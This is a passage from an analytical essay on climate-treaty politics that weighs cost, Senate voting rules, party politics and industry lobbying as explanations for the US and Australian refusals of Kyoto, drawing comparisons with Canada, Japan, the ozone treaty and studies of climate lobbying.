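Montgomery and Bernstein later moved to another firm, NERA Economic Consulting. In March 2017 they and several colleagues published a report on limits on industrial emissions, paid for by the American Council for Capital Formation, a Washington lobbying group. President Trump relied on the report in June when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. He said the country would lose 2.7 million jobs by 2025 under the agreement. In his interview with Franta three months later, Bernstein complained that people used such reports to argue that because a policy would eliminate some jobs,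 the government should do nothing.

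## The case that national costs, voting rules and party politics set the positions

The Energy Information Administration, which took no money from the oil industry, expected Kyoto to cost the United States more in 2010 than the industry's own consultants did. People who hold the national-cost view see this as a sign that the treaty was a bad bargain. They argue that the United States and Australia faced unusually steep cuts from their projected emissions, that most of the benefit would go to other countries, and that the treaty set no limits for rivals such as China. On this view, a government that served its own voters would reject the treaty without any lobbying, and American voting rules would make that decision hard to reverse.

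### Ozone and climate compared

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the fullest statement of this view in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), which compares Kyoto with the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Both treaties deal with long-lived gases that many countries emit, and the United States was the most important participant in both. But the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in March 1988, and nearly every country ratified it.

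Sunstein argues that American officials judged the Montreal and Kyoto protocols by what they would do for Americans. The United States had so much to lose from a thinner ozone layer that it would have gained from making the cuts Montreal required even if no other country had joined. Prominent estimates suggested that the country would spend a lot and gain little if it alone complied with Kyoto, and that it would still lose on balance if every other party complied too.

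This is a claim about what officials believed, and Sunstein does not endorse any particular set of figures, so one objection is that industry paid for some of the studies behind those beliefs. The objection has limited force for economists' estimates. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett 1998) cites a forecast by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer of $125 per ton of carbon around 2010 if countries did not trade permits. That was far below the price in the oil industry's study, but Sunstein relies on a later book by the same two economists for the conclusion that the United States would lose. The objection is stronger for senators, because Chuck Hagel presented them with an estimate from a study that the American Petroleum Institute had paid for.

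The comparison with Montreal cannot show whether national costs or business interests mattered more, because both favored the ozone treaty and counted against a climate treaty. American companies led the development of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals but sharply opposed limits on greenhouse gases.

### Vulnerability and abatement cost

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) had already proposed a general version of the argument in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*. They sorted countries by how much an environmental problem would harm them and how much reducing it would cost them.

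| | Low abatement cost | High abatement cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander | Dragger |
| **High vulnerability** | Pusher | Intermediate |

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta sort countries into four groups. Pushers want strict rules, draggers resist them, and the other two groups have weaker or mixed motives. They applied the scheme to the ozone layer and to acid rain in Europe, and described it as a partial explanation.

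By Sunstein's account, the United States was a dragger over Kyoto. Australia is harder to place. Its coal made cuts expensive, but as a hot, dry country with a large farming industry it also had a lot to lose from warming, which would make it an intermediate. The scheme does not predict what an intermediate will do, because it has good reasons both to support cuts and to oppose them. Australia did both. In 1990 Bob Hawke's government set a target of cutting emissions by 20 percent, and in 2002 John Howard's government refused to ratify Kyoto.

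### How steep the cuts were

Barrett's article lists each country's Kyoto target beside its projected carbon dioxide emissions for 2000, both relative to 1990, which allows a rough check on the claim about steep cuts. The last column below shows how much each country would have had to cut from the projected level to meet its target.

| | Kyoto target (1990 = 100) | Projection for 2000 | Cut needed |
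|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 94 | 110 | 15% |
| New Zealand | 100 | 116 | 14% |
| United States | 93 | 104 | 11% |
| European Union | 92 | 103 | 11% |
| Japan | 94 | 104 | 10% |
| Norway | 101 | 111 | 9% |
| Australia | 108 | 115 | 6% |

On these figures, the American task was no harder than the European one, and Australia's was the easiest of the seven. Canada and New Zealand both ratified, though they needed larger cuts than the United States or Australia.

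But the projections stop at least eight years before the target period, and American emissions were growing quickly. The EIA's forecast for 2010 implied a cut of about 30 percent. The European figure also depends heavily on Germany, where emissions fell after unification. The other fourteen members were on course to emit about 9 percent more than in 1990. So the claim is reasonable for the United States, at least given what forecasters believed at the time.

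The cost of cutting emissions doesn't explain Australia's refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. The forecast that ministers had in 2002 implied a cut of only about 3 percent, so Prime Minister John Howard must have had another reason, such as his complaint that Australia's competitors had no limits on their emissions.

### Benefits abroad and rivals without limits

Suppose ten countries can each cut a ton of carbon for $50, and each ton cut prevents $100 of damage, spread evenly over the ten. A country that cuts alone pays $50 and gets back $10. If all ten cut, each pays $50 and gets back $100. But a country that then drops out saves $50 and suffers only $10 more damage, so each does best if it stops cutting while the others continue.

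Barrett built a theory of environmental treaties on this temptation to free-ride. No one can force a country to join a treaty, and a member can withdraw, so members must have their own reasons to stay. Barrett calls such a treaty "self-enforcing" in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), he concluded that a treaty must change countries' incentives to join and comply, as well as set out what they must do.

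Kyoto did little of this. Barrett thought its overall cut was close to ideal for the world, provided every country took part and made the cuts where they were cheapest. But the negotiators had put off deciding how to enforce the treaty, and a country that stayed out faced almost no penalty. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, also blamed free-riding for Kyoto's failure. In his model, groups of countries that don't penalize outsiders are stable only if they cut very little, but small trade penalties could hold a large group together.

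Sunstein thought the United States had less reason to join Kyoto than a country has to cooperate in the usual free-riding problem. Suppose one of the ten countries would suffer only 4 percent of the damage. It would pay $50 and get back $40 even if all ten made their cuts, so it would refuse even if it knew that its refusal would make the other nine give up.

Free-riding alone does not explain why these two countries refused to ratify. Australia produced about 2 percent of the industrialized countries' carbon dioxide in 1990, so its own cuts would barely have changed its climate, but the same was true of Norway, which did ratify.

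The exemption for developing countries added a second cost. A factory in China would pay nothing for its emissions, while one in the United States might pay $125 or more per ton of carbon. Companies would have reason to move energy-intensive production to China, and the emissions would move with it. Economists call this leakage, and it worried senators mainly because of jobs. Robert Byrd explained the "serious harm" in his resolution as "capital flight and a loss of jobs in the United States".

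Trade unions had the same worry. In 1997 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected to binding limits that left out countries such as China, and the United Mine Workers helped sponsor that year's advertising campaign against the treaty. Union opposition mattered because many Democratic senators depended on union support. It also shows that resistance to Kyoto extended beyond company boards. It is weaker evidence that the country as a whole stood to lose, because miners and mine owners both depended on coal sales, and the miners' union campaigned alongside the employers.

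### Sixty-seven senators

American voting rules gave the regions with the highest costs a veto. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and every state has two senators regardless of its population, so the senators of 17 states can block one. *Why the United States did not become a party* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010) reports that senators from coal, oil, manufacturing and farming states were generally hostile to a carbon price and to Kyoto in particular.

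After the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution 95 to 0, the Clinton administration had to either meet its conditions or change many senators' minds. Even if all five absent senators had favored Kyoto, ratification by a full Senate would have required 62 of the 95 to switch. Congress would also have had to pass laws to carry out the cuts. Opponents can delay a bill in the Senate indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so a president who avoided the treaty vote could still have been blocked there.

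The US Senate's two-thirds rule blocks a treaty only when many senators oppose it, and the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously under the same rule. The main objection to the argument that voting rules set the US position is therefore that lobbyists helped create the opposition to climate treaties.

Hovi and colleagues also attribute part of the opposition to many senators' anger that the administration had accepted the Berlin Mandate, which exempted developing countries, against the advice of several members of Congress. The senators felt that no one had consulted them, and the idea of a resolution grew out of that frustration. In March 1995, before the Berlin conference, members of a House committee were already asking for assurances that the United States would not sign a treaty that left out major emitters. The Global Climate Coalition drew up its plan to influence key members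 of Congress four months later, but it had been making the same demand in public since 1992, so the timing does not show that the members reached their view independently.

The Senate's rule affected Australia only indirectly, by helping to keep the United States out.

### What the negotiators thought they were doing

Putnam's theory of two-level games implies that negotiators will avoid a treaty that one of the main countries cannot ratify. At Kyoto they agreed on one anyway. To find out why, Hovi and colleagues interviewed nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans who had taken part in the climate talks or observed them closely. They first asked each person for an explanation, then read out three of their own:

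- Other delegations thought that the Senate was bluffing.
- European governments preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it.
- Clinton and Vice President Al Gore had already given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that would make them look friendly to the climate.

The explanation about Clinton and Gore received the most support and the harshest criticism. One American said that Clinton "was not even thinking about sending the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate". Interviewees recalled that the American delegation had insisted on only returning emissions to their 1990 level until Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible. Critics replied that both men cared about the climate and that the administration kept looking for a treaty it could ratify. In November 1998 Argentina's president announced that his country would accept a voluntary limit, and the United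 States signed the protocol within 24 hours.

The explanation that others had misread the Senate ranked second among interviewees overall and first among the Norwegians. One German said most delegations believed an American president could override the Senate if he really wanted to. Few interviewees accepted the explanation about European preferences, partly because the Europeans had conceded so much to keep the Americans in.

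The interviewees were recalling events from about ten years earlier, and five of the nine Americans had worked in Clinton's White House or State Department, so their own reputations were at stake. Still, the interviews are good evidence that the Senate was a real obstacle and that many insiders recognized this at the time.

The interviews reveal much less about lobbying, because all three explanations take the Senate's opposition as given. When the interviewers asked for a better explanation, no one offered more than the beginnings of one. This is slight evidence against the producer-influence view, but the interviewers asked mainly about the bargaining at Kyoto. One American thought the opposition could have been reduced. This person thought the administration had put hundreds of people to work on the international talks but made no comparable effort at home to "quiet the losers and create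 winners".

### In and out of the Paris Agreement

Party politics played a small part in the Byrd-Hagel vote, because both parties supported the resolution. Since then, American membership of climate treaties has come to depend on who is president.

| Date | President | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Ratifies the climate convention |
| April and September 2016 | Barack Obama | Signs the Paris Agreement, then formally accepts it |
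| November 2020 | Donald Trump | First withdrawal from Paris takes effect |
| January 2021 | Joe Biden | Accepts Paris again, with effect from 19 February |
| January 2025 | Donald Trump | Gives notice of a second withdrawal from Paris |
| February 2026 | Donald Trump | Gives notice of withdrawal from the convention |

The United States' second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025). 21st Century Chronicle gives the dates of the earlier exit and return. A separate UN notice, *United States of America* (2026), sets the country's departure from the climate convention for 27 February 2027. In December 2026 the country is therefore outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention.

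The United States has largely stopped acting as a party to the climate treaty. It sent no delegation to the annual conference in 2025 or 2026. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* (2026) notes that it also failed to submit a required emissions report in 2025.

These reversals were possible because a president can make them alone. Under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own emissions target, which is not legally binding, so Obama joined without asking for the Senate's consent. A president can also leave without it. According to Just Security, most legal scholars think a president may withdraw even from a treaty the Senate has approved if the treaty allows withdrawal, although the courts have never settled the question.

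*Trump Illegally Quits World's Bedrock Climate Treaty* (2026), from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, blames the US exit from the treaty on "corporate fossil fuel interests". But coal and oil companies also had a large stake in American policy in 2021, when Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement. Because that stake stays much the same, it cannot by itself explain why the US position changes with each new president.

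High national costs cannot explain the changes in the US position either, because they did not rise and fall with the elections. Clean energy also became much cheaper over the period, which should have made the United States more willing to stay, according to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme. Of the three parts of the national-cost view, only party politics fits the timing.

Defenders of the producer-influence view can answer that parties depend on donors. Companies may have shaped one party's position over many years, and that position becomes the country's when the party wins power. The coal industry donated to George W. Bush's campaign before he rejected Kyoto, which fits this account. But donations are ambiguous evidence of influence, because companies also give money to politicians who already agree with them.

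The reversals also concern the Paris Agreement, which requires much less than Kyoto did. Through six presidents of both parties, the United States has never ratified a binding limit on its greenhouse gas emissions. Sunstein expected this when he wrote that American participation in Kyoto was unlikely whatever the president's party. Elections can explain why the country enters and leaves the Paris Agreement, but its refusal of binding limits must have a cause that persists across administrations. Industry pressure, high costs and the two-thirds rule are all possible causes.

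In Australia, a change of government led to a binding commitment when Labor ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2007. But party alone does not fully explain Australia's positions, since Bob Hawke and Paul Keating both led Labor governments and took different positions on climate.

The United States may change course again. Democrats won the congressional elections of November 2026, and *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that American lawmakers and governors at that month's climate conference promised a return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". They cannot deliver it while Trump is president, but *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) describes hopes for a return if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

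By then the United States will have left the convention, and only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement. A new president would have to rejoin the convention first, which takes effect after 90 days, and then the Paris Agreement, which takes another 30. Just Security argues that the Senate's consent of 1992, given without opposition, is still valid and would cover rejoining the convention. If a president had to ask for consent again, 34 senators could block it.

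## The case that rival domestic interests decide, and the evidence from comparing countries

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol even though it needed a deeper emissions cut than the United States to meet its target and its oil industry campaigned hard against the treaty. High costs and industry opposition together are therefore not enough to keep a country out. The domestic-conflict view explains such cases by the balance between winners and losers within each country.

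This view's weakness is that almost any outcome fits it after the fact. If a country ratifies a treaty, proponents can conclude that the groups that stood to gain were stronger than those that stood to lose, and they can conclude the opposite if it refuses. The view is useful only if they specify in advance which groups will be strong and why.

### The dispute over free-riding

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that scholars have blamed free-riding for weak climate policy without much evidence. They tested two predictions of the free-riding theory against policy data, archives and interviews. Under the theory, governments should cut emissions more when others cut and less when others stop, and they should do little without a treaty that restrains free-riders.

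The American rejection of Kyoto in March 2001 tested the first prediction. Governments that had made their cuts conditional on American ones should have abandoned the treaty. Instead, the European Union, Norway and Japan ratified it by June 2002, and Canada and New Zealand followed in December. Among the larger industrialized countries, only Australia joined the United States in refusing. The evidence also goes against the second prediction, since Finland, Norway and Sweden introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before the climate convention existed. Aklin and Mildenberger conclude that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and with or without a treaty.

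Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that the standard models of collective action imply neither prediction, so the tests provide no evidence about free-riding. A small change to the earlier ten-country example shows why. Each ton cut is still worth $10 to the country that cuts it and $100 to all ten together, but suppose that the first tons are cheap to cut and later ones cost more. A purely selfish government will cut until the next ton costs $10, with or without a treaty, although all ten countries would be better off if each continued until the next ton cost $100. If one country then gives up, each of the other nine still gains $10 from every ton it cuts, so they keep cutting as much as before. Countries in this model free-ride by cutting too little, not by cutting nothing or copying a country that quits.

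This objection seems correct about the models. Aklin and Mildenberger answered it in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), whose title restates their complaint. They had already accepted in their original article that free-riding and domestic conflict often predict the same behavior.

Country size gives a better test of the free-riding explanation. A large country suffers more of the world's climate damage, so it gains more from its own cuts. If governments were simply selfish, those of large countries should do the most. Yet small countries such as Norway and Sweden taxed carbon early, while the United States did not. Free-riding alone would not lead us to expect this, but evidence from two Nordic countries with plenty of hydropower can't settle the matter.

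Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries were more likely to pass climate laws after other countries had passed more of them, contrary to another common assumption, that a government does less when others do more. The study covers about 200 countries from 1990 to 2024 and allows for fixed differences between countries and for each country's own trend. If other countries had passed 10 percent more laws in the previous year, a country's chance of passing one was about 2.6 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 34 percent. Melnick attributes this to governments learning from each other whether green policies are worthwhile.

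Melnick treats these results as correlations, and they may have a simpler cause. Cheaper solar panels or an approaching climate summit could prompt many governments to act in the same year without learning from one another. The count also includes laws on adapting to climate change, which don't impose costs on foreign competitors or limit emissions.

For Kyoto, the dispute weakens the claim that the United States and Australia refused because they expected others to do the work, but not the simpler claim that both governments thought the treaty's burdens outweighed its benefits. The explanations are also compatible. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, treats lobbying by fossil-fuel producers as one reason countries fail to cooperate.

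### Polluters in both parties

Mildenberger's book *Carbon Captured* (2020), which compares Norway, Australia and the United States, argues that opponents of costly climate policy have influence inside whichever main party is in power. Companies with high emissions usually influence the main conservative party through business associations, while their workers influence the main party of the left through unions. Mildenberger calls this "double representation". When the government changes, the opponents' influence on the governing party shifts from business associations to unions, or the reverse.

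The view that rival domestic interests decide a country's position explains several facts that the other views explain less easily. Democrats as well as Republicans voted for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, and ordinary industry lobbying would explain the Republican votes better than the Democratic ones. The miners' union and the coal companies sponsored the same television campaign. In Australia, Paul Keating's Labor government was reluctant to make climate commitments before John Howard's conservatives were.

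However, both countries have shown less continuity than the theory predicts. American membership of the Paris Agreement has changed with each new president since Obama. Double representation may have described the Democrats well in 1997 but much less well by 2021, after the number of coal miners had fallen and Republicans had won many coal-state seats.

### Owners of assets that lose or gain value

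*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) offers a theory of how the balance between rival domestic interests changes. It distinguishes owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, from owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property, fisheries and farms in dry areas. "Assets" includes labor, so a coal miner's skills count too. Many investors hold both kinds and can sell one to buy the other, but an oil company cannot turn a refinery into something else without a large loss.

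The theory assumes that political power comes from the value of what people own. Owners can spend some of their wealth on lobbying, and governments hesitate to damage a valuable industry even if nobody lobbies. Climate policy reduces the value of oil fields and coal plants, which weakens their owners in the next political fight and makes further policy easier. Blocking a policy has the opposite effect. The political effects of a small early victory can therefore matter more than the emissions it prevents. Colgan, Green and Hale expect the conflict to become "existential" as the stakes rise from lower profits to the loss of whole industries or coastal towns.

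They also separate free-riding from obstruction. A free-rider welcomes other countries' emissions cuts, whereas Saudi Arabia opposes them because they reduce demand for its oil, and it has worked to undermine the scientific reports behind the climate talks. The distinction also applies to Australia, whose coal exporters would lose customers if Japan cut its emissions, whether or not Australia ratified anything. It also explains why the Global Climate Coalition spent money opposing a treaty for everyone instead of asking only for an American exemption.

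The theory is more convincing about why oil companies resist climate policy than about who will defeat them. Its claim about the owners of assets threatened by climate change has little support so far. A critic writing for E-International Relations, an online publication, points out that these owners have not determined national positions. The Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, has been a lukewarm participant in climate policy. The Maldives has campaigned eloquently at the United Nations, but it has had little effect on large emitters and has done little at home. Owners of beach houses face the problem Olson described, since there are many of them and the damage lies years ahead.

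### BP and the divisions in business

BP left the Global Climate Coalition in October 1996, the first important break among the large oil companies. In May 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, said at Stanford University that companies should consider climate policy once a link between emissions and warming was a serious possibility, without waiting for proof. Shell left the coalition in 1998 and Ford in December 1999. DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors followed in early 2000.

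BP had commercial reasons to take a softer line. It sold natural gas, which produces about half as much carbon dioxide as coal when power stations burn it, so a carbon price could increase gas sales. It also had a small solar business that Browne planned to expand. A company that accepted some regulation could also hope to influence the details. BP later promoted emissions trading, which was cheaper for it than fixed rules for each plant.

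These reasons do not fully explain the split, because Exxon also owned a lot of gas and kept fighting limits. In *Climate Change and the Oil Industry* (2003), the political scientists Jon Birger Skjærseth and Tora Skodvin compared Exxon, Shell and Norway's Statoil. They found that differences between the companies' businesses explained little, and that the politics of their home countries explained more. Voters and governments in Europe already favored limits, but the US Senate did not.

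If that is right, it complicates the producer-influence view, because national politics shaped the companies' positions as well as being shaped by them. When a country refuses a treaty that its industry opposes, it may do so for the same reasons that made opposition attractive to the industry.

Leaving the coalition also required little of the companies. BP remained a member of the American Petroleum Institute, which continued to oppose Kyoto, and BP staff had helped organize the 1996 Paris symposium where the industry's favorite cost models were presented. The car companies left after Kyoto had already stalled in the Senate. American business was divided, but this did not change the American position, which is hard to reconcile with the view that national positions simply follow the balance of business opinion.

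Companies can also take both sides at once. *The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018), a review of research on American lobbying, describes a study by the political scientist Jacob Grumbach of companies that belonged both to a group supporting climate legislation and to a coal-power group opposing it. Grumbach concluded that these companies preferred no law but wanted to help write one if it was coming. They stopped lobbying for legislation as soon as the threat of a law was gone. Other companies had a more straightforward interest. Power companies with a lot of gas-fired capacity lobbied for the 2009 climate bill, while those with a lot of coal-fired capacity lobbied against it.

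### DuPont and the ozone layer

People who believe that companies can be won over usually cite DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that destroy ozone. DuPont resisted regulation for about a decade. In September 1986 an industry alliance that included DuPont accepted the idea of international limits on CFCs, and DuPont soon endorsed a worldwide limit. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol a year later. In March 1988 DuPont refused a request from senators to stop making CFCs. Within weeks, after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, it promised to phase them out.

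The usual commercial explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs. CFCs were cheap and had many producers. Substitutes would sell at much higher prices and few companies could make them, but customers would have no reason to switch unless governments restricted CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued along these lines in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). DuPont also feared that the United States would regulate alone, as it had with aerosol cans in 1978, and that it would lose sales to European rivals, whereas an international limit would bind everyone.

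Edward Parson disputed the first part of this story in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it had none ready to sell and thought they were about five years away. The candidate chemicals were not secret, and Britain's ICI was working on them too. In Parson's account, DuPont was responding to the prospect of regulation and to new science, and the profitable substitutes came afterwards. His criticism weakens the idea that DuPont had a hidden technical lead more than the idea that it feared a unilateral American rule.

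By the end of 1986 American negotiators were proposing to phase out most CFCs eventually, which went well beyond the limit DuPont had endorsed. So the company's change of position made the treaty easier, particularly in the Senate, but it did not set the government's demands. DuPont could also be flexible because CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its sales. With carbon dioxide, a company like BP, which could sell more gas, is closer to DuPont's position than a coal producer such as Peabody, which has no comparable business to fall back on.

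### Japan ratifies without America

Japan is the hardest case for both the producer-influence view and the national-cost view. Keidanren, the country's main business federation, wanted only voluntary measures and objected to ratifying the Kyoto Protocol without the United States. The industry ministry shared many of its worries. Japanese factories were already efficient, so further cuts were expensive, and ABARE's model had put Japan among the countries with the highest costs per person. Japan nevertheless ratified on 4 June 2002.

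Some of Japan's reasons for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol had little to do with economic interests. The treaty was named after a Japanese city, and abandoning it would have embarrassed the government that had hosted the conference. The environment ministry, environmental groups and members of parliament from several parties all pressed for ratification. This supports the view that rival domestic interests decide national positions only if those interests include the concerns of people with no money at stake.

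The American exit also increased Japan's bargaining power, because with Australia doubtful as well, the protocol could hardly enter into force without Japan. At the talks in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001, Japanese negotiators used this position to win the right to count 13 million tons of carbon a year absorbed by managed forests, equal to about 3.9 percent of Japan's 1990 emissions. Japan's target was a cut of 6 percent, so forest credits could cover almost two-thirds of it.

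Keidanren lost on ratification but got much of what it wanted afterwards. The government's plan of March 2002 relied heavily on industry's own voluntary commitments and imposed no cap on companies' emissions. From 2008 to 2012 Japan emitted on average 1.4 percent more than in its base year, and it met its target by counting the carbon its forests absorbed and buying credits abroad. In December 2010 it refused a further round of Kyoto targets, on the grounds that the United States and China had none. That refusal fits the national-cost view's emphasis on competitors better than anything Japan did in 2002.

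Looking only at ratification would therefore understate what Japanese industry achieved, because a lobby that cannot keep its country out of a treaty may still be able to hold down its own compliance costs.

### Canada joins and leaves

Canada resembled the United States more than any other ratifier did. It had a similar target, a cut of 6 percent, and an energy-intensive economy that sold most of its exports to the United States, which was outside the treaty. Oil producers, manufacturers, chambers of commerce and the government of Alberta, the main oil province, campaigned against ratification in 2002 with the familiar arguments about jobs and costs. The House of Commons approved ratification by 195 votes to 77 that December, and the government ratified a week later.

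*The Road Not Taken* (2007), by the political scientist Kathryn Harrison, examines why Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and the United States did not. Business opposition was strong in both countries, and few voters cared enough about climate change to decide an election on it. Harrison attributes the different outcomes to a combination of leaders' beliefs and institutions. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien wanted to ratify, was about to retire, and led a disciplined majority in parliament. A Canadian cabinet can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote, so holding one in the Commons was a political choice. Bill Clinton and Al Gore needed the votes of 67 senators.

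The comparison is good evidence that the Senate's two-thirds rule mattered, and it shows that industry opposition could fail in a very similar economy. It is weaker evidence about Bush, who did not want to ratify and never tested the rule.

Canadian companies also won concessions. In December 2002 the natural resources minister assured oil producers in a letter that they would pay no more than 15 Canadian dollars per ton of carbon dioxide to comply in the treaty's first period. Neither Chrétien nor his Liberal successor imposed strong limits on industrial emissions, and by 2009 Canada was emitting about 17 percent more than in 1990.

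Canada's withdrawal in December 2011 is easier to explain but harder to use as evidence, because several things had changed at once. Stephen Harper's Conservatives, whose strongest support was in Alberta, had won office in 2006 and a parliamentary majority in May 2011. Oil sands production had grown quickly. The environment minister said that meeting the target would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign credits. The case fits all three views. The change of government suggests domestic conflict, Harper's ties to oil-producing Alberta suggest producer influence, and the expected spending on credits suggests national cost.

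The cost argument deserves some weight here because the bill was due soon and fairly easy to estimate, unlike the costs forecast in the 1990s. But much of the bill resulted from earlier Canadian governments' failure to act, partly out of consideration for the companies that had opposed ratification. Canada could also leave without a penalty, which was the weakness Barrett had seen in the treaty.

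### What had changed in Australia by 2007

Australia's reversal supports the domestic-conflict view more clearly than the other cases do. Coal was no less important in 2007 than in 2002, the producers still had their money and their access to officials, and the treaty's terms were the same, but a new government with different supporters ratified it within weeks.

But several other things had changed. A long drought had made climate change a concern for farmers and city-dwellers, and Howard himself had promised an emissions trading system before the election. Business had also divided. In 2006 a group of large companies, including BP's Australian arm, the bank Westpac and two insurers, publicly called for early action and a price on carbon. Insurers are among the few rich and well-organized groups that Colgan, Green and Hale would count as owners threatened by climate change, so their part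 in the call modestly supports the weaker half of the theory.

Ratification also required little further action from Australia, which was already close to its target. Producers could not prevent it, but they were much more effective against Labor's attempts to make domestic polluters pay. Labor's emissions trading bills failed in the Senate in 2009 despite generous free permits for exporters, and the carbon price it introduced in 2012 lasted two years before a conservative government repealed it.

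Across these countries, ratification depended more on who governed and how many people could veto the decision than on how strongly industry opposed it. This counts against the claim that producers determined whether countries joined, though producers may still have had a large say over how much joining cost them. The comparison covers only a handful of countries that differed in many ways at once, so it can rule out simple explanations more easily than it can measure how much each cause contributed.

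### Measuring lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill

Lobbying records in the United States allow a more exact approach, but only for domestic legislation and only for the years after the fight over Kyoto. In a 2018 article, Brulle searched the descriptions in federal lobbying reports from 2000 to 2016 for terms such as "climate change", "Kyoto" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 matching reports. He then estimated spending from the share of each sector's reports that mentioned these subjects.

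The total came to more than $2 billion, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent the most, $554 million, followed by fossil-fuel companies with $370 million and transportation with $252 million. Together, these sectors and the main business associations outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1.

Brulle sorted organizations by industry, not by position, and some of the utilities were lobbying for legislation, so that ratio does not mean ten dollars were spent against climate policy for every dollar in favor. The figures also leave out advertising and public relations, where much of the industry's effort went in 1997.

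Spending rose and fell with the chance that Congress would act. It grew from about $58 million in the 2003–2004 Congress to $716 million in the 2009–2010 Congress, when Democrats controlled the government and tried to pass the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped national emissions and let companies trade permits. The bill passed the House in June 2009, the year climate lobbying peaked, and died in the Senate in 2010. A simple comparison of money and results would be misleading, because companies spend most when they are most likely to lose. Brulle states that the article does not measure the effect of lobbying. It cites a study of 98 policy issues in which the side with more resources had no consistent advantage, while the side defending the status quo had a large one.

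Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, tried to measure the effect directly. To find out which companies would gain or lose from Waxman-Markey without relying on the companies' own statements, they compared share prices with prices in a prediction market, where people bet on whether the United States would adopt such a policy. Suppose the chance of passage implied by the prediction market rises from 40 to 50 percent, and a company's shares fall by 0.5 percent more than the stock market as a whole. Moving from certain failure to certain passage, a change ten times as large, would then lower the company's share value by about 5 percent.

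They matched these estimates with lobbying records and found that companies spent more when they had more to gain or lose. The expected losers included Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). General Electric and the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric were among the expected winners and also among the largest spenders. The two sides spent similar amounts, but the statistical analysis suggested that the expected losers' spending was more effective.

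In the last step, Meng and Rode used a model in which companies compete to change the bill's odds of passing. They estimated that lobbying by both sides combined had reduced its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. They multiplied those 13 points by 467 billion dollars, an estimate of the climate damage the bill would have prevented, to get an expected cost of about 60 billion dollars.

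This is the best quantitative evidence for producer influence on American climate policy, but it holds only if the bettors were well informed, share prices responded to the bill and not to other news on the same days, and the contest model describes how lobbying works. The method covers only companies with listed shares. Meng and Rode could not tell why the losers were more effective. They suggested that the losers might have been better organized or better informed, or might also have lobbied on related issues.

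Even if the estimate is right, the bill would still have had a 45 percent chance of failing without any lobbying. In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng lists other common explanations for the failure, including the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost the Democrats the 60 votes they needed to end debate, and Obama's decision to put health care first. An effect of 13 points can decide a close contest, but it would not have come close to producing 67 votes for Kyoto in a Senate that had just voted 95 to 0 the other way, unless lobbying also accounted for much of that majority.

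The study implies that because the losers' lobbying was so effective, giving them more free permits could have made the bill more likely to pass. But Japan and Canada had made similar concessions through voluntary plans and price guarantees, and their experience shows that a government can concede so much to opponents that its policy does little to reduce emissions.

### Lobbyists at recent climate conferences

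The most widely reported figures on industry influence are counts of fossil-fuel lobbyists at the annual UN climate conferences. They come mainly from Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 campaign groups that wants the industry excluded. Its researchers search the published list of participants for people with links to oil, gas and coal.

At least 1,773 fossil-fuel lobbyists attended the 2024 climate conference in Baku, according to Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*, and 1,602 attended the 2025 conference in Belém, according to Arab News' *Fossil fuel lobbyists out in force at Amazon climate talks* (2025). Although their number fell by about a tenth, their share of participants rose to a record of about 1 in 25 because total attendance fell more steeply. Some reports, such as Down To Earth's *COP30*, mistakenly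 described the number itself as a record.

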